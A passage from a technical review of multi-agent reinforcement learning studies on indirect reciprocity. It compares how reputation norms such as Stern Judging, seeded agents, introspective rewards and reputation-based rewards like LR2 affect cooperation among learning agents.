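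This comparison is between whole policies, whereas Q-learning compares single actions. Anastassacos and colleagues do not say whether the simulated encounter uses the action the agent has just taken or draws a new one from its policy. If it draws a new one, an agent that usually defects gets no immediate bonus for an exploratory act of help, and the bonus adds noise to the estimates without helping the agent tell which action was better. They report that rewards varied more in these experiments, so they trained the agents for longer.

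### The link to assortative matching

Anastassacos and colleagues justify the new reward by analogy with assortative matching, in which similar individuals are more likely to meet. Economists had already studied almost the same formula. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences survive when individuals act on their own preferences but their evolutionary success depends on actual payoffs. They consider an individual who uses strategy x against a partner using y and has the utility

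(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where π is the material payoff. The second term is what the individual would get if both used x, and Alger and Weibull relate it to Kant's categorical imperative. The weight κ, which they call the degree of morality, corresponds to w. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) puts the same weighted sum into written instructions for language-model agents.

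The weight that evolution favours in this model equals the index of assortativity, σ. This index measures how much more likely an individual is to meet a given type if it belongs to that type, in the limit where one type is very rare. In the donation game, a rare cooperator among defectors meets another cooperator with probability σ and earns σb − c on average, while the defectors earn almost nothing. Cooperators therefore do better if σ > c/b, the same threshold that applies to w. An introspective agent behaves as though it had probability w of meeting its own copy.

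The 2021 experiments, however, paired agents at random, which makes σ zero. In that case, Alger and Weibull expect the purely selfish type to survive. Their result explains why agents with the altered reward would cooperate, but not why they would prevail in a randomly mixed population. Reputations might protect them, since an introspective agent that also discriminates can refuse to help defectors. Otherwise, they need another source of assortment, such as the one in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), where agents can leave an unsatisfactory match and pair up with others of their own type.

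*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) gives the self-encounter full weight without adding to the reward. Its Q-learners update their estimates only after steps in which all agents chose the same action. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and never learns how much it could gain by exploiting a cooperator. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that the agents' estimates converge to the same values, which favour the policy each agent would want everyone to follow. Their agents cooperated in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary independent Q-learners defected.

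These agents learn from payoffs they actually received, so they avoid the noise of a simulated encounter and do not need to know the payoff matrix, but they must receive a signal of whether everyone acted alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defection. In the donation game, an agent that never learns from being exploited has no reason to stop helping a defector, so a persistent defector could keep exploiting the others. Kant-Q shows that an unaltered reward does not guarantee that agents cooperate out of self-interest, because a designer can also change which experiences they learn from.

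### What α means and which value worked best

The 2021 paper uses α inconsistently. In the formula, α is the weight on the real payoff, so α = 1 means no introspection. But Anastassacos and colleagues also call α the level of introspection. They report cooperation of about one half at α = 1 and explain that maximum introspection overwhelms the signal from the environment. That explanation makes sense only if the weights are reversed. They also say in one place that cooperation peaks at α = 0.8 and in another that the optimal level is 0.6.

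At α = 0.6, the confusion over the weights matters little, because the weight on self-play is 0.4 under the printed formula and 0.6 if the weights were reversed, both well above the threshold of 0.2. At α = 0.8, the printed formula gives a weight of exactly 0.2. The bonus then only cancels the cost of helping, so any benefit from reputation would favour cooperation. With the weights reversed, the weight would be 0.8. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* follows the printed formula and puts α on the actual reward.

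The reported cooperation rate of one half at α = 1 fits the reversed reading better, under which α = 1 means introspection alone. The agents' treatment of real partners would then have had little or no effect on their reward, and agents choosing at random would cooperate half the time. If α = 1 meant no introspection, the agents should have cooperated about as rarely as the unaided learners did.

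### Why introspection alone stops at 75 percent

Introspection raised cooperation to at most 75 percent, even though almost 90 percent of the learned policies were conditional at the level Anastassacos and colleagues call optimal. They attribute the gap to disagreement about the labels, since some agents were discriminators and others followed the mirror rule.

The introspective reward cannot favour one reading over the other. A discriminator labelled good would help its copy, since the copy is also labelled good, but so would an agent labelled bad that follows the mirror rule. Both earn the full bonus of b − c, weighted by w.

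Stern Judging then keeps the two groups apart. A discriminator stays good by helping good partners and refusing bad ones. A mirror agent stays bad by doing the opposite, because the norm condemns both helping the bad and refusing the good. When a discriminator meets a mirror agent, each refuses the other and both keep their labels. Cooperation therefore occurs only between agents that follow the same rule. In a population of ten, leaving exploration and errors aside, that gives:

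| Split between the two rules | Pairs that cooperate |
|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| 9 and 1 | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| 8 and 2 | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| 5 and 5 | 20 of 45 (44%) |

These figures are calculated from the norm, not measured. They show how an average of 75 percent can arise even if nearly every agent is willing to cooperate, either because most runs include one or two dissenters or because agents unite in some runs and divide evenly in others. Little in the environment resolves an even split, because neither label attracts much more help than the other and an agent therefore gains little by changing sides. Anastassacos and colleagues add that the resulting failures to cooperate occasionally let unconditional defectors in.

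### Combining the two remedies

Seeding tells learners which label to aim for, and introspection makes helping attractive before others reward it. Anastassacos and colleagues combined the two under the imposed norm, and also in the decentralised setting, where randomly chosen agents act as judges. They report the following cooperation levels:

| Who assigns labels | Seeds | Introspection | Cooperation |
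|---|---|---|---|
| Central observer using Stern Judging | none | yes | at most 75% |
| Central observer using Stern Judging | 5% | yes, α = 0.6 | at least 90% |
| The agents themselves | 50% | no | 30% between learners |
| The agents themselves | 50% | yes, α = 0.6 | 80% |

Adding introspection cut the required share of seeds from 20 percent to 5 percent under the imposed norm. Anastassacos and colleagues do not state the population size for this experiment, but it must have been at least twenty, since 5 percent of ten agents is half an agent.

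One condition covers both remedies. For a learner with a good label facing a good partner, helping pays if

wb + (1 − w)γxb > c,

ignoring any effect that a change of label has on later bonuses. Without introspection, w is zero and this reduces to the seeding threshold. Without discriminators, x is zero and it reduces to w > c/b. At w = 0.4 the first term is already 2, twice the cost, so the seeds do not have to make a good reputation profitable. They only have to tip the population towards one reading of the labels, and a single seed among twenty agents may be enough to do that.

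The decentralised setting is harder because good conduct may not earn a good label. As in the previous section, m is the amount by which helping a good partner raises the chance of being labelled good. With five seeds in a group of ten, x is at least 5/9 for every learner, and γmxb exceeds c once m is above about 0.36. If the seeds judged reliably, m should pass that threshold even if the learners' verdicts were uninformative, because seeds make up roughly half the judges. Yet without introspection the learners cooperated only 30 percent of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues do not say which norm the seeds applied when judging, so it is unclear whether m was too low or the learners failed to respond to an incentive that existed.

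Introspection alone did considerably better than seeding alone in this setting, but cooperation still did not emerge consistently, and Anastassacos and colleagues found that the agents' strategies remained uncoordinated. The altered reward makes helping attractive even if labels are meaningless, but it does not help agents learn to judge well, because neither remedy rewards judging.

With both remedies, cooperation reached 80 percent, and the agents converged on a shared norm in 75 percent of cases. That norm was image scoring rather than Stern Judging, and the agents acted as discriminators.

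Anastassacos and colleagues describe this combination as a stable equilibrium, but that conflicts with the theory of image scoring, in which unconditional cooperators can replace discriminators and then be replaced by defectors. In this experiment, half the population were seeds whose strategy was fixed, so however generous the learners became, more than half of each learner's possible partners still refused to help agents with a bad label. Defection therefore remained unprofitable as long as the judges were reasonably consistent. The seeds may have stabilised cooperation, and it is unclear whether the learned norm could sustain it without them.

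The remedies also differ in what would remain if the designer removed them after training. Seeding changes how much a learner gains from a good reputation but leaves its reward as the game's own payoff. Under the imposed norm, if all eight learners had become discriminators, the designer could remove the two seeds and helping good partners would still be each learner's best response. Introspection changes the reward itself. If the designer removed it from a population that agreed on the labels, cooperation could also continue. In a population evenly divided over the labels, cooperation would probably collapse, because a good label would attract roughly as much help as a bad one, and helping would lower a learner's payoff without earning anything in return. Anastassacos and colleagues kept both remedies in place throughout, so their results show that the remedies can produce cooperation but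 not whether it would continue without them.

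## Q-learning agents that do cooperate under an imposed norm

Smit and Santos found that independent Q-learners can cooperate under Stern Judging with no seeded agents and no intrinsic reward. This challenges the view that such learners need help even when they have a good norm. But the result depends on a benefit ten times the cost, and at that ratio the agents in the 2021 study also cooperated about 40 percent of the time, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Later experiments provide stronger evidence that Q-learners can cooperate without such help.

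### Fifty learners in two groups

Smit and Santos wanted to know whether cooperation would be fair as well as common, so they divided 50 agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. In each interaction of their one-sided donation game, one random agent is the donor and another is the recipient, and only the donor acts and gets a new label. The donor sees the recipient's label and whether they are in the same group, but not its own label. A Q-table therefore has eight entries, for two actions in each of four situations.

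The norm combines one of the 16 second-order norms for encounters within a group with one for encounters between groups, which gives 256 combinations. The experimenters fix the norm throughout, whereas in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, agents learn it along with the policy.

All 50 agents learn, each from its own payoffs, with a constant learning rate and exploration rate of 0.1 each. In the main learning experiments, b is 10 and c is 1. One in a hundred intended donations fails, and one in a hundred new labels is reversed. Each norm gets 50 runs of 250,000 interactions, so each agent takes part in about 10,000 interactions per run. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), a shorter paper on the same model, starts the agents from random Q-values and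 adds a 1 percent chance of misreading a partner's label.

The update rule has no discount factor and no estimate of the next situation's value. A donor in situation s that takes action a moves Q(s, a) a tenth of the way towards −c if it helped, or towards 0 if it refused. A recipient updates the Q-value for its own most recent action as a donor, moving it a tenth of the way towards b if it received help, or towards 0 if it didn't.

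This solves the problem of delayed reward neatly. Under a second-order norm, an agent's label depends only on its last act as a donor, apart from errors. Any help it receives before it next acts as a donor is therefore a response to that act. An agent is a donor as often as it is a recipient, so on average half the updates to an entry carry the cost and half carry the help that followed. The estimates settle around

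Q(s, cooperate) ≈ ½(b·p₁ − c) and Q(s, defect) ≈ ½b·p₀,

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of receiving help with the label that each action earns. These expressions follow from the update rule and are not in the papers. If a share x of the others discriminate and the rest defect, helping a good partner raises the chance of receiving help by x, so helping pays if xb > c. This is the inequality from the first section with γ set to 1.

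The agents receive only the environment reward, but the designers also gave them the knowledge that help received now is a consequence of the last donation decision. Under a third-order norm, where older conduct also affects the label, crediting help to the last decision would sometimes credit the wrong act.

### Cooperation under each norm

When the same norm applied within and between groups, the agents reached the following levels of cooperation at b/c = 10. The predictions are for the most cooperative stable state in a very large population without exploration.

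| Norm | Predicted cooperation | Learned cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 97% | 65% |
| Shunning | 33% | 12% |
| Image scoring | 0% | 10% |
| Simple Standing | 97% | 9% |

Random exploration alone produces about 5 percent cooperation, so only Stern Judging clearly worked. A population of discriminators with these errors and this exploration rate would reach nearly 90 percent, so Stern Judging's average of 65 percent across runs would be consistent with roughly seven runs in ten ending in cooperation. Smit and Santos report that agents under Stern Judging learned conditional rules fairly consistently, but not in every run.

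The failure of Simple Standing is more surprising, since theory rates it as highly as Stern Judging. Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need a strict norm. The estimates above suggest a reason. In a population of discriminators with b = 10, the differences between the Q-values of the two actions are roughly:

| Norm | Advantage of helping a good partner | Advantage of refusing a bad partner |
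|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Simple Standing | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Image scoring | 4.5 | −4.5 |

Under Simple Standing, an agent keeps its good label whether or not it helps a bad partner, so refusing saves only the cost of helping. This small advantage is hard to detect because, with a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate reflects roughly the last twenty outcomes, which range from −1 to 10, and typically fluctuates by a little over 1. Many agents will therefore learn to help bad partners by mistake, and defectors can exploit them. Under Stern Judging, an agent that makes this mistake loses its good label, and the difference is large enough to detect despite the noise. Under image scoring, helping bad partners is not a mistake.

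Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a lower learning rate would help agents keep cooperating under Simple Standing, but might also make cooperation harder to reach.

### How cooperation can leave out the minority

Smit and Santos measure fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so 1 means equality. With Stern Judging applied everywhere, learners reached 0.91. Keeping Stern Judging within groups and changing only the norm between groups had little effect on overall cooperation but a large effect on fairness:

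| Norm between groups | Cooperation | Fairness | Predicted fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 65% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Shunning | 72% | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Simple Standing | 61% | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Image scoring | 60% | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The overall cooperation rate is a poor measure of the minority's behavior because about 81 percent of encounters are between two majority agents. The norm within groups governs 90 percent of a majority agent's encounters but only 8 percent of a minority agent's. Overall cooperation therefore stayed between 9 and 16 percent when image scoring or Simple Standing applied within groups, whatever norm applied between groups. With Shunning within groups, it was 46 to 53 percent as long as a different norm applied between groups, probably because agents could then regain a good label in encounters with the other group.

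The minority also can't sustain cooperation alone. If the majority ignores labels, at most four of a minority agent's 49 possible partners might reward a good label. With b = 10, a good label then brings an expected benefit of at most 0.82, less than the cost of cooperating, which is 1. This agrees with the stability analysis, in which Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of a norm and one action rule per group. In every stable combination where the majority always defected, the minority did too, but in some stable combinations the majority cooperated while the minority defected.

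Fairness scores do not show which group is worse off, and with image scoring between groups, that group may differ between theory and learning. The predicted cooperation of 87.5 percent and fairness of 0.87 fit a state in which the majority discriminates among its own members and helps every minority agent, while the minority helps nobody. Each majority agent benefits from a good label because its own group rewards it, and under image scoring, helping anyone in the minority earns one. Minority agents receive help regardless of their labels, so they gain nothing by helping and are better off than the majority.

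In learning populations, however, Smit and Santos report that often only the majority received the benefits of cooperation under this pair of norms. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the labels are arbitrary. Suppose the majority settles on the mirror rule, under which agents help only group members labelled 0. A majority agent then benefits from carrying a 0. Image scoring assigns a 0 for any refusal, so refusing to help a minority agent both avoids the cost of helping and earns the useful label. The majority therefore learns to cooperate only with itself, and the minority, which gets no help whatever it does, learns to defect.

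When Shunning or Simple Standing applies between groups, a majority agent trying to get a 0 never does better by helping a minority agent. Of the four norms, only Stern Judging treats the two labels symmetrically, so when it applies everywhere, a population can include the minority under either reading of the labels.

The learned policies fit this account. Smit and Santos report that agents often learned to help only members of their own group who had a bad label. They also found that with Stern Judging within groups and Simple Standing between them, runs fell into three patterns about equally often. If these patterns were cooperation with everybody, cooperation within the majority only and general defection, the averages would be about 54 percent cooperation and a fairness of 0.59, close to the reported 61 percent and 0.54. A designer who chose this norm based on the stability analysis would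 expect perfect fairness but get it in only some of the runs.

### Two later results without groups

Chiva Gil returned to the two-sided game in a doctoral project on reputation in Markov games, which are multi-step games in which agents' actions change the situation they face next. The project's first published results, in a three-page paper from 2026, cover a simple case in which the experimenter pairs all 500 agents at random for a Prisoner's Dilemma at each step, and a central norm updates their labels. The experimenter doesn't seed the population or change the agents' rewards. Chiva Gil presents this as an advantage over methods based on intrinsic rewards, since agents receive public information and use it only if doing so increases their reward.

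Stern Judging and Simple Standing both led to cooperation, while image scoring, Shunning and a norm that labels everybody bad led to mutual defection. Simple Standing did not lead to cooperation among Smit and Santos's agents, however. Chiva Gil attributes the outcome to early competition between discriminating and defecting. Cooperation takes over only if enough agents discriminate before defection has spread.

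Chiva Gil found that Stern Judging needs fewer discriminators than Simple Standing to tip the population into cooperation. The paper offers no derivation, but the advantages of each action suggest a possible reason. Suppose that a good label raises an agent's chance of receiving help by a small amount d, too little to make helping worthwhile. Under Stern Judging, refusing a good partner is then better than helping by only c − db, and refusing a bad partner is better by c + db. Agents therefore stop helping bad partners sooner than good ones. For a while this leaves more discriminators than before, which raises d and may carry the population over the threshold. Under Simple Standing, refusing a bad partner is better by only c, so agents stop helping good and bad partners at more similar speeds, and the increase in discriminators is smaller.

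The paper compares algorithms at benefit-to-cost ratios from 2 to 8 but shows the cooperation rates only as curves. It does not give the learning rate, discount factor, initial Q-values or number of runs. Chiva Gil plans to move on to games such as Cleanup, in which cooperating takes a sequence of actions, and to replace the central norm with gossip between agents, which may be dishonest.

Geng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that learners can escape defection. They imposed each of the leading eight norms in turn on agents whose initial Q-values all favoured defection. Under each norm, the agents could reach the corresponding cooperative strategy, again with no seeds and no added reward. The agents observed both their own and their partner's label. The eight norms include Simple Standing, so this is a second case of learners cooperating under it.

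A separate simulation used 100 agents at b/c = 5, the ratio at which the 2021 learners mostly defected, and averaged 100 runs. The agents moved from defecting to discriminating, but they used image scoring and had refusal of bad partners built in, so they only had to learn to cooperate with good ones. Their exploration rate also started at 1 and declined to 0.01, so at first they acted entirely at random, whatever their Q-values favoured, and could sample every situation before settling. This makes starting from Q-values that favour defection easier than starting in a population that actually defects.

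The agents in that simulation averaged over batches of 64 experiences. This leaves less noise than updating after every encounter, but enough for the occasional escapes described in the second section. If the agents in the leading-eight simulations also learned from such batches, that might be why they could detect the small advantage of refusing bad partners under Simple Standing.

### Which differences from 2021 matter

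The table compares the 2021 experiment with the two later ones that report cooperation under Stern Judging in most detail.

| | Anastassacos and colleagues | Smit and Santos | Chiva Gil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 10 | 50, in two groups | 500 |
| Game | two-sided | one-sided | two-sided |
| What an agent sees | partner's label; own label unclear | partner's label and group | both labels |
| Credit for later help | through the value of the next situation | directly to the last act as donor | through the value of the next situation |
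| Discount factor | 0.99 | none | not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | not stated |
| Exploration | constant, 0.1 | constant, 0.1 | random choices at an unstated rate |
| Initial Q-values | not stated | random | not stated |
| Updates | from a buffer refreshed each episode | after every interaction | several versions |
| Reversed labels | 0.1% | 1% | not stated |
| Encounters per agent | about 400,000 | about 10,000 | not stated |
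| Runs | 20 | 50 | not stated |
| Cooperation at b/c = 10 | about 40% | 65% | not tested |

Some of these differences cannot explain the better results. Exploration was the same in the first two studies. Smit and Santos's study had more label errors and far less training, both of which should have made cooperation harder. A larger population also gives learners no obvious advantage, because a large surplus of discriminators is less likely to arise by chance among 500 agents than among ten.

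Cooperation doesn't require the one-sided game either, since Chiva Gil and Geng and colleagues obtained it in two-sided games. Smit and Santos think the one-sided game makes learning slightly less consistent, because rewards arrive later. But it may have helped indirectly by making their credit assignment very accurate.

The most plausible cause is how agents connect their conduct to its consequences. If the 2021 agents saw only their partner's label, their update could not reflect the benefit of a good reputation, as the second section explained. The three later studies avoid this problem, and all report cooperation. Smit and Santos credit later help to the act that earned it, and the other two studies let agents see their own label. Chiva Gil investigated the choice of state representation and concludes that it plays a crucial role, which supports this explanation. But the three-page paper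 does not show how agents that see one label compare with agents that see both.

The lack of a discount factor may matter for a related reason. In the 2021 setup, even an agent that saw its own label would have had to detect a difference of about 1 percent between two large long-run values. Smit and Santos's estimates cover only the period until the agent next acts as a donor. At b = 10, helping a good partner among discriminators is worth about 4.5 and refusing is worth nothing. This difference, together with the higher learning rate, lets agents respond within a few dozen updates when others begin to discriminate. None of these papers reports a reputation experiment that varies only the discount factor or only the learning rate.

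The papers do report comparisons under Stern Judging for two other candidate causes. One is the initial Q-values, which Smit and Santos found matter a lot at lower benefit-to-cost ratios. They conclude that when the benefit is low, a population needs some initially cooperative agents to reach cooperation, and they suggest that seeding such agents could make Stern Judging more effective. Their results are therefore consistent with much of the 2021 claim at b/c = 5, the ratio at which Anastassacos and colleagues tested their remedies. The difficulty is reaching cooperation, not keeping it stable, because the number of stable combinations in Smit and Santos's analysis is the same for ratios from 1.2 to 10.

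Chiva Gil compared four algorithms that handle experience differently. Two learned online, after each encounter: standard Q-learning and SARSA, which updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. The other two learned from batches, either averaging the corrections or applying them one after another. Applying them in sequence moves frequently visited Q-table entries further, and this frequency-dependent updating made cooperation easier to reach. Anastassacos and colleagues also learned from stored experience, but their formula describes a single update and they do not mention averaging. If they applied the updates in sequence, they were already using the batch method that favours cooperation more, so batching would not explain why their agents failed.

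## Rewards tied to an agent's own reputation

Learners can stay stuck in defection because a good reputation brings no benefit while partners ignore it. A designer can avoid this by rewarding agents directly for a good reputation, even if nobody acts on it. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). Every agent learns, and no norm is given in advance, so the agents have to work out how to judge each other. LR2 produces a lot of cooperation, but critics object that its reward assumes the value of a good reputation instead of letting agents discover it.

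### How LR2 turns judgements into rewards

The main experiments place 400 agents on a square grid whose edges wrap around. In each round, an agent chooses one action and plays it against all four of its neighbours. It can therefore respond to its neighbourhood as a whole, but it cannot help a good neighbour while refusing a bad one, as a discriminator would.

Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. If one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. When T + S = 1, this is a donation game with benefit b = T and cost c = −S. If T = 1.33 and S = −0.33, the benefit is about four times the cost.

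Each agent has two neural networks. One chooses the action from the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours. The other sees what the neighbours did and how others have assessed them, and gives each neighbour a score. The agent's reputation P is a running average of the scores it receives:

Pₜ = αPₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the average of its four neighbours' latest scores. Lin and colleagues report that α is 0.5 in the released code. At that value, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 whose neighbours all score it 0 falls to 0.45 after one round and about 0.23 after two.

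The reputation then rescales the environment reward r:

reward = [β + (1 − β)P] × r.

With β = 1 the agent would receive the plain environment reward. With β = 0.6, an agent with the worst possible reputation keeps 60 percent of what it earns. The table applies this formula at T = 1.33 and S = −0.33:

| | Environment reward | Reward at P = 0.9 | Reward at P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, four cooperating neighbours | 5.32 | 5.11 | 3.40 |
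| Cooperator, four cooperating neighbours | 4.00 | 3.84 | 2.56 |
| Cooperator, four defecting neighbours | −1.32 | −1.27 | −0.84 |

A defector with a high reputation earns more than a cooperator with the same reputation. Once the defector's reputation has dropped to 0.1, it earns 3.40, less than the 3.84 that a cooperator with a high reputation earns. Its neighbours are still helping it, but the formula deducts part of what they give.

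Agents learn how to score their neighbours from the way those scores change the neighbours' behaviour. A score has no effect until the neighbour has updated its action policy on the rescaled reward. Training therefore alternates. The action policies update, the agents play again, and each judge then adjusts its scoring according to what it now earns. The judge's reward is based on the difference between its payoff from each neighbour and its average payoff per neighbour. Ren and colleagues print this as a sum over all neighbours, which always equals zero, so the method presumably uses each difference separately. They also subtract a penalty, weighted by μ, when a judge disagrees with the other agents scoring the same neighbour. A small weight of 0.2 gave the most cooperation.

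### From a Prisoner's Dilemma to a stag hunt

If judges were perfect, cooperators would have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0. A defector would then earn βT from each cooperating neighbour, and cooperating would be the better reply to a cooperator whenever βT < 1. But defecting is still the better reply to a defector, because a good reputation slightly increases the loss from being exploited, as the last row of the table shows. The rescaled game is therefore a stag hunt, and universal defection remains an equilibrium.

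An agent does better by cooperating only if enough of its neighbours do. That share follows from the formula, and it can be compared with the cooperation that Ren and colleagues report for three values of β. The comparison assumes S = −0.33, the value they use with these temptations elsewhere:

| β | Share of neighbours that must cooperate | Reported cooperation at T = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 98% |
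| 0.6 | 62% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 4% |

Agents initially cooperate about half the time, so the first case begins near the threshold and the others below it. Ren and colleagues observe that cooperation first declines, then recovers as agents learn to give defectors low scores. During the recovery, cooperators form clusters in which most of an agent's neighbours cooperate.

Cooperation does not require clusters, however. When the experimenters matched agents at random instead of on a grid, with one or four partners per round, cooperation was 98 to 99 percent at all four temptation values from 1.30 to 1.37. On the grid, it fell from 82 to 15 percent over the same range. With eight partners, cooperation collapsed both on a grid and under random matching. The threshold calculation does not explain why cooperation succeeded with random partners or why it collapsed with eight.

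### What the agents learned

The agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each run had 10,000 episodes of 20 rounds, and Ren and colleagues averaged five runs. They compared LR2 with two alternatives. In the baseline, agents see their neighbours' past actions but have no reputations. In the ablation, agents learn to act and to judge as in LR2, but β is set to 1, so that reputation is meant to serve only as information. Cooperation was as follows:

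| Game (T, S) | Baseline | Reputation as information | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1.3, −0.3) | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Snowdrift (1.3, 0.3) | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| Stag hunt (0.7, −0.3) | 28% | 99% | 100% |

In the snowdrift game, cooperating is the better reply to a defector, so even selfish agents should cooperate some of the time. The rescaled reward made a large difference only in the harder Prisoner's Dilemma, where the benefit is 4.3 times the cost.

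The judges learned to separate the two kinds of conduct. At the end of training, defectors had average reputations below 0.1, while cooperators had about 0.75 even at T = 1.37, where cooperation was failing. In effect, the agents learned something close to image scoring. An appendix replaces the learned judges with fixed norms, and the results support this reading:

| Source of the judgements | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
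|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple Standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern Judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed norms. But image scoring comes within five percentage points of LR2 throughout, and Simple Standing does better than LR2 at the two highest temptations.

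The order of the norms is almost the reverse of what theory predicts for indirect reciprocity. This makes sense if the fixed norms fed into the same rescaled reward. Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation. Under LR2, nobody has to refuse help, because the reward formula already penalizes agents with bad reputations, so a norm that marks down every defection works well. Under Stern Judging, many agents in a mostly defecting population are labeled good, which protects them from the penalty.

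### Does the reward assume the conclusion?

Lin and colleagues object that LR2 "hard-codes precisely the claim the paper intends to demonstrate", namely that a higher reputation is beneficial. An agent trained this way would learn to protect its reputation even if every other agent ignored that reputation.

One of the LR2 experiments supports the objection. Ren and colleagues replaced some of the agents with selfish ones that cared only about the environment reward. At T = 1.30, replacing 10 percent of the agents reduced cooperation from 82 to 35 percent, and replacing 30 percent reduced it to zero. If neighbours had been rewarding good reputations with help, the selfish agents should have found it profitable to cooperate too. If the selfish 10 percent had all defected and nobody else had changed, cooperation would still have been about 74 percent. Many of the other agents therefore stopped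 cooperating as well, although only about a third of agents on such a grid would have a selfish neighbour. This suggests that the cooperation depended on nearly everyone receiving the altered reward.

Lin and colleagues also examined the released code and found two versions of the reward. If the reputation coefficient is below 1, the code uses the formula in the paper. If it is 1 or more, the code adds the coefficient times P to the environment reward. The default coefficient is 4, so the code adds this bonus by default. They used that default when they tested LR2 against their own method.

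The difference matters because the additive bonus removes the dilemma. In a donation game, cooperating with four neighbours costs 4c. If judges are accurate, a bonus of 4 exceeds this cost for any c below 1, whatever the neighbours do. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, but it still is under the published formula. The circularity objection is therefore much stronger against the default code than against the method in the paper.

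The paper describes only the multiplicative form, and its appendix tables fit that form. The standard results on the grid exactly match the column for β = 0.6. An additive bonus of 4 should also have kept cooperation high at T = 1.37, but cooperation there was only 15 percent. However, the main text reports that LR2 maintained cooperation at temptations as high as T = 2, which would require a lower β or a different reward. With β = 0.6, a defector with no reputation at all would earn 4.8 from four cooperators, while a cooperator would earn at most 4.

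The two versions also raise a doubt about the ablation, which seems to be the best evidence for discovery. At T = 1.1, agents that learned their own norm and were supposed to receive only the environment reward cooperated 95 percent of the time. But if Ren and colleagues ran this ablation by setting the coefficient to 1 in the released code, the agents would also have received a bonus of P. Cooperating with four neighbours lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4 in the easier Prisoner's Dilemma and by 1.2 in the harder one. A bonus of up to 1 could make up for the loss in the easier game, where the agents cooperated, but not in the harder one, where they defected. This does not prove that the bonus was present, because the easier game's ratio of 11 to 1 also makes cooperation easier to learn without a bonus. Rerunning the ablation with the bonus explicitly removed would show whether the agents needed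 it to cooperate.

The best defence of LR2 is that it addresses a different problem. Ren and colleagues assume that agents care about their reputations, and study how agents with private opinions can come to agree on whom to regard as good. The reward makes a high score valuable, but judges could still give high scores to defectors or score at random. They learned to favour cooperators because doing so changed their neighbours' behaviour in ways that benefited the judges. The published formula also leaves universal defection as an equilibrium, so the agents still had to escape it.

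This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the result shows. Each judge can reduce a neighbour's reward without giving up any of its own, so its scores act as penalties, and no agent has to learn to treat those with bad reputations differently.

### An earlier model with a motive for reputation

Agents that care about their reputations may still be a good model of people. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compares agents given this motive with human players. Both played Clean Up, a video-game-like task in which five players collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow only if the players keep a nearby river clean, and players cannot collect apples while cleaning.

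Each agent's contribution score k goes up by 1 in every step in which it cleans and otherwise fades by 3 percent a step. With k̄ as the group average, the agent's reward in each step is roughly

apples collected − 2.7 × max(k̄ − k, 0) − 0.18 × max(k − k̄, 0).

The two weights vary a little between agents. The penalty for having a lower reputation than the group is 15 times the penalty for being equally far ahead, so agents' main incentive is to avoid falling behind. The small penalty for being ahead represents a dislike of being exploited.

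McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, agents could see how much each player had recently contributed. In the anonymous condition, heavy noise corrupted this information. They also recruited 120 people, who played in groups of five under both conditions. For the people, anonymity meant that all the other players looked alike and their contributions were hidden. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later account of the same experiments, give these averages per group:

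| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| Agents: total score | 604 | 339 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| People: total score | 1,227 | 982 |

The task settings differed between agents and people, so only the direction of the effect is comparable. In both cases, groups with identifiable members cleaned more, earned more, and took turns at the river more often instead of each player looking after its own stretch. The designers had not built turn-taking into the reward, so the agents discovered a way of organising their cooperation.

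The agents did not have to discover that reputation matters, because the intrinsic reward already made them value it. Nor did they have to discover what earns a good reputation, which Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation, since their model assumes everyone knows that cleaning is what counts. The comparison between conditions also cannot separate other players' responses from the effect of the intrinsic reward. According to McKee and colleagues, anonymity weakens the influence of the intrinsic motive, so the agents may have cleaned less simply because the reward had become a poor guide. Testing whether other players' reactions make a reputation valuable would require identifiable agents without the intrinsic reward.

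Hughes and colleagues defend the added reward by arguing that agents do not depend on it for their return. It is never positive, and by the end of training it is much smaller than the reward from apples. They interpret it as a nudge that helps the population explore and discover that cleaning is worthwhile.

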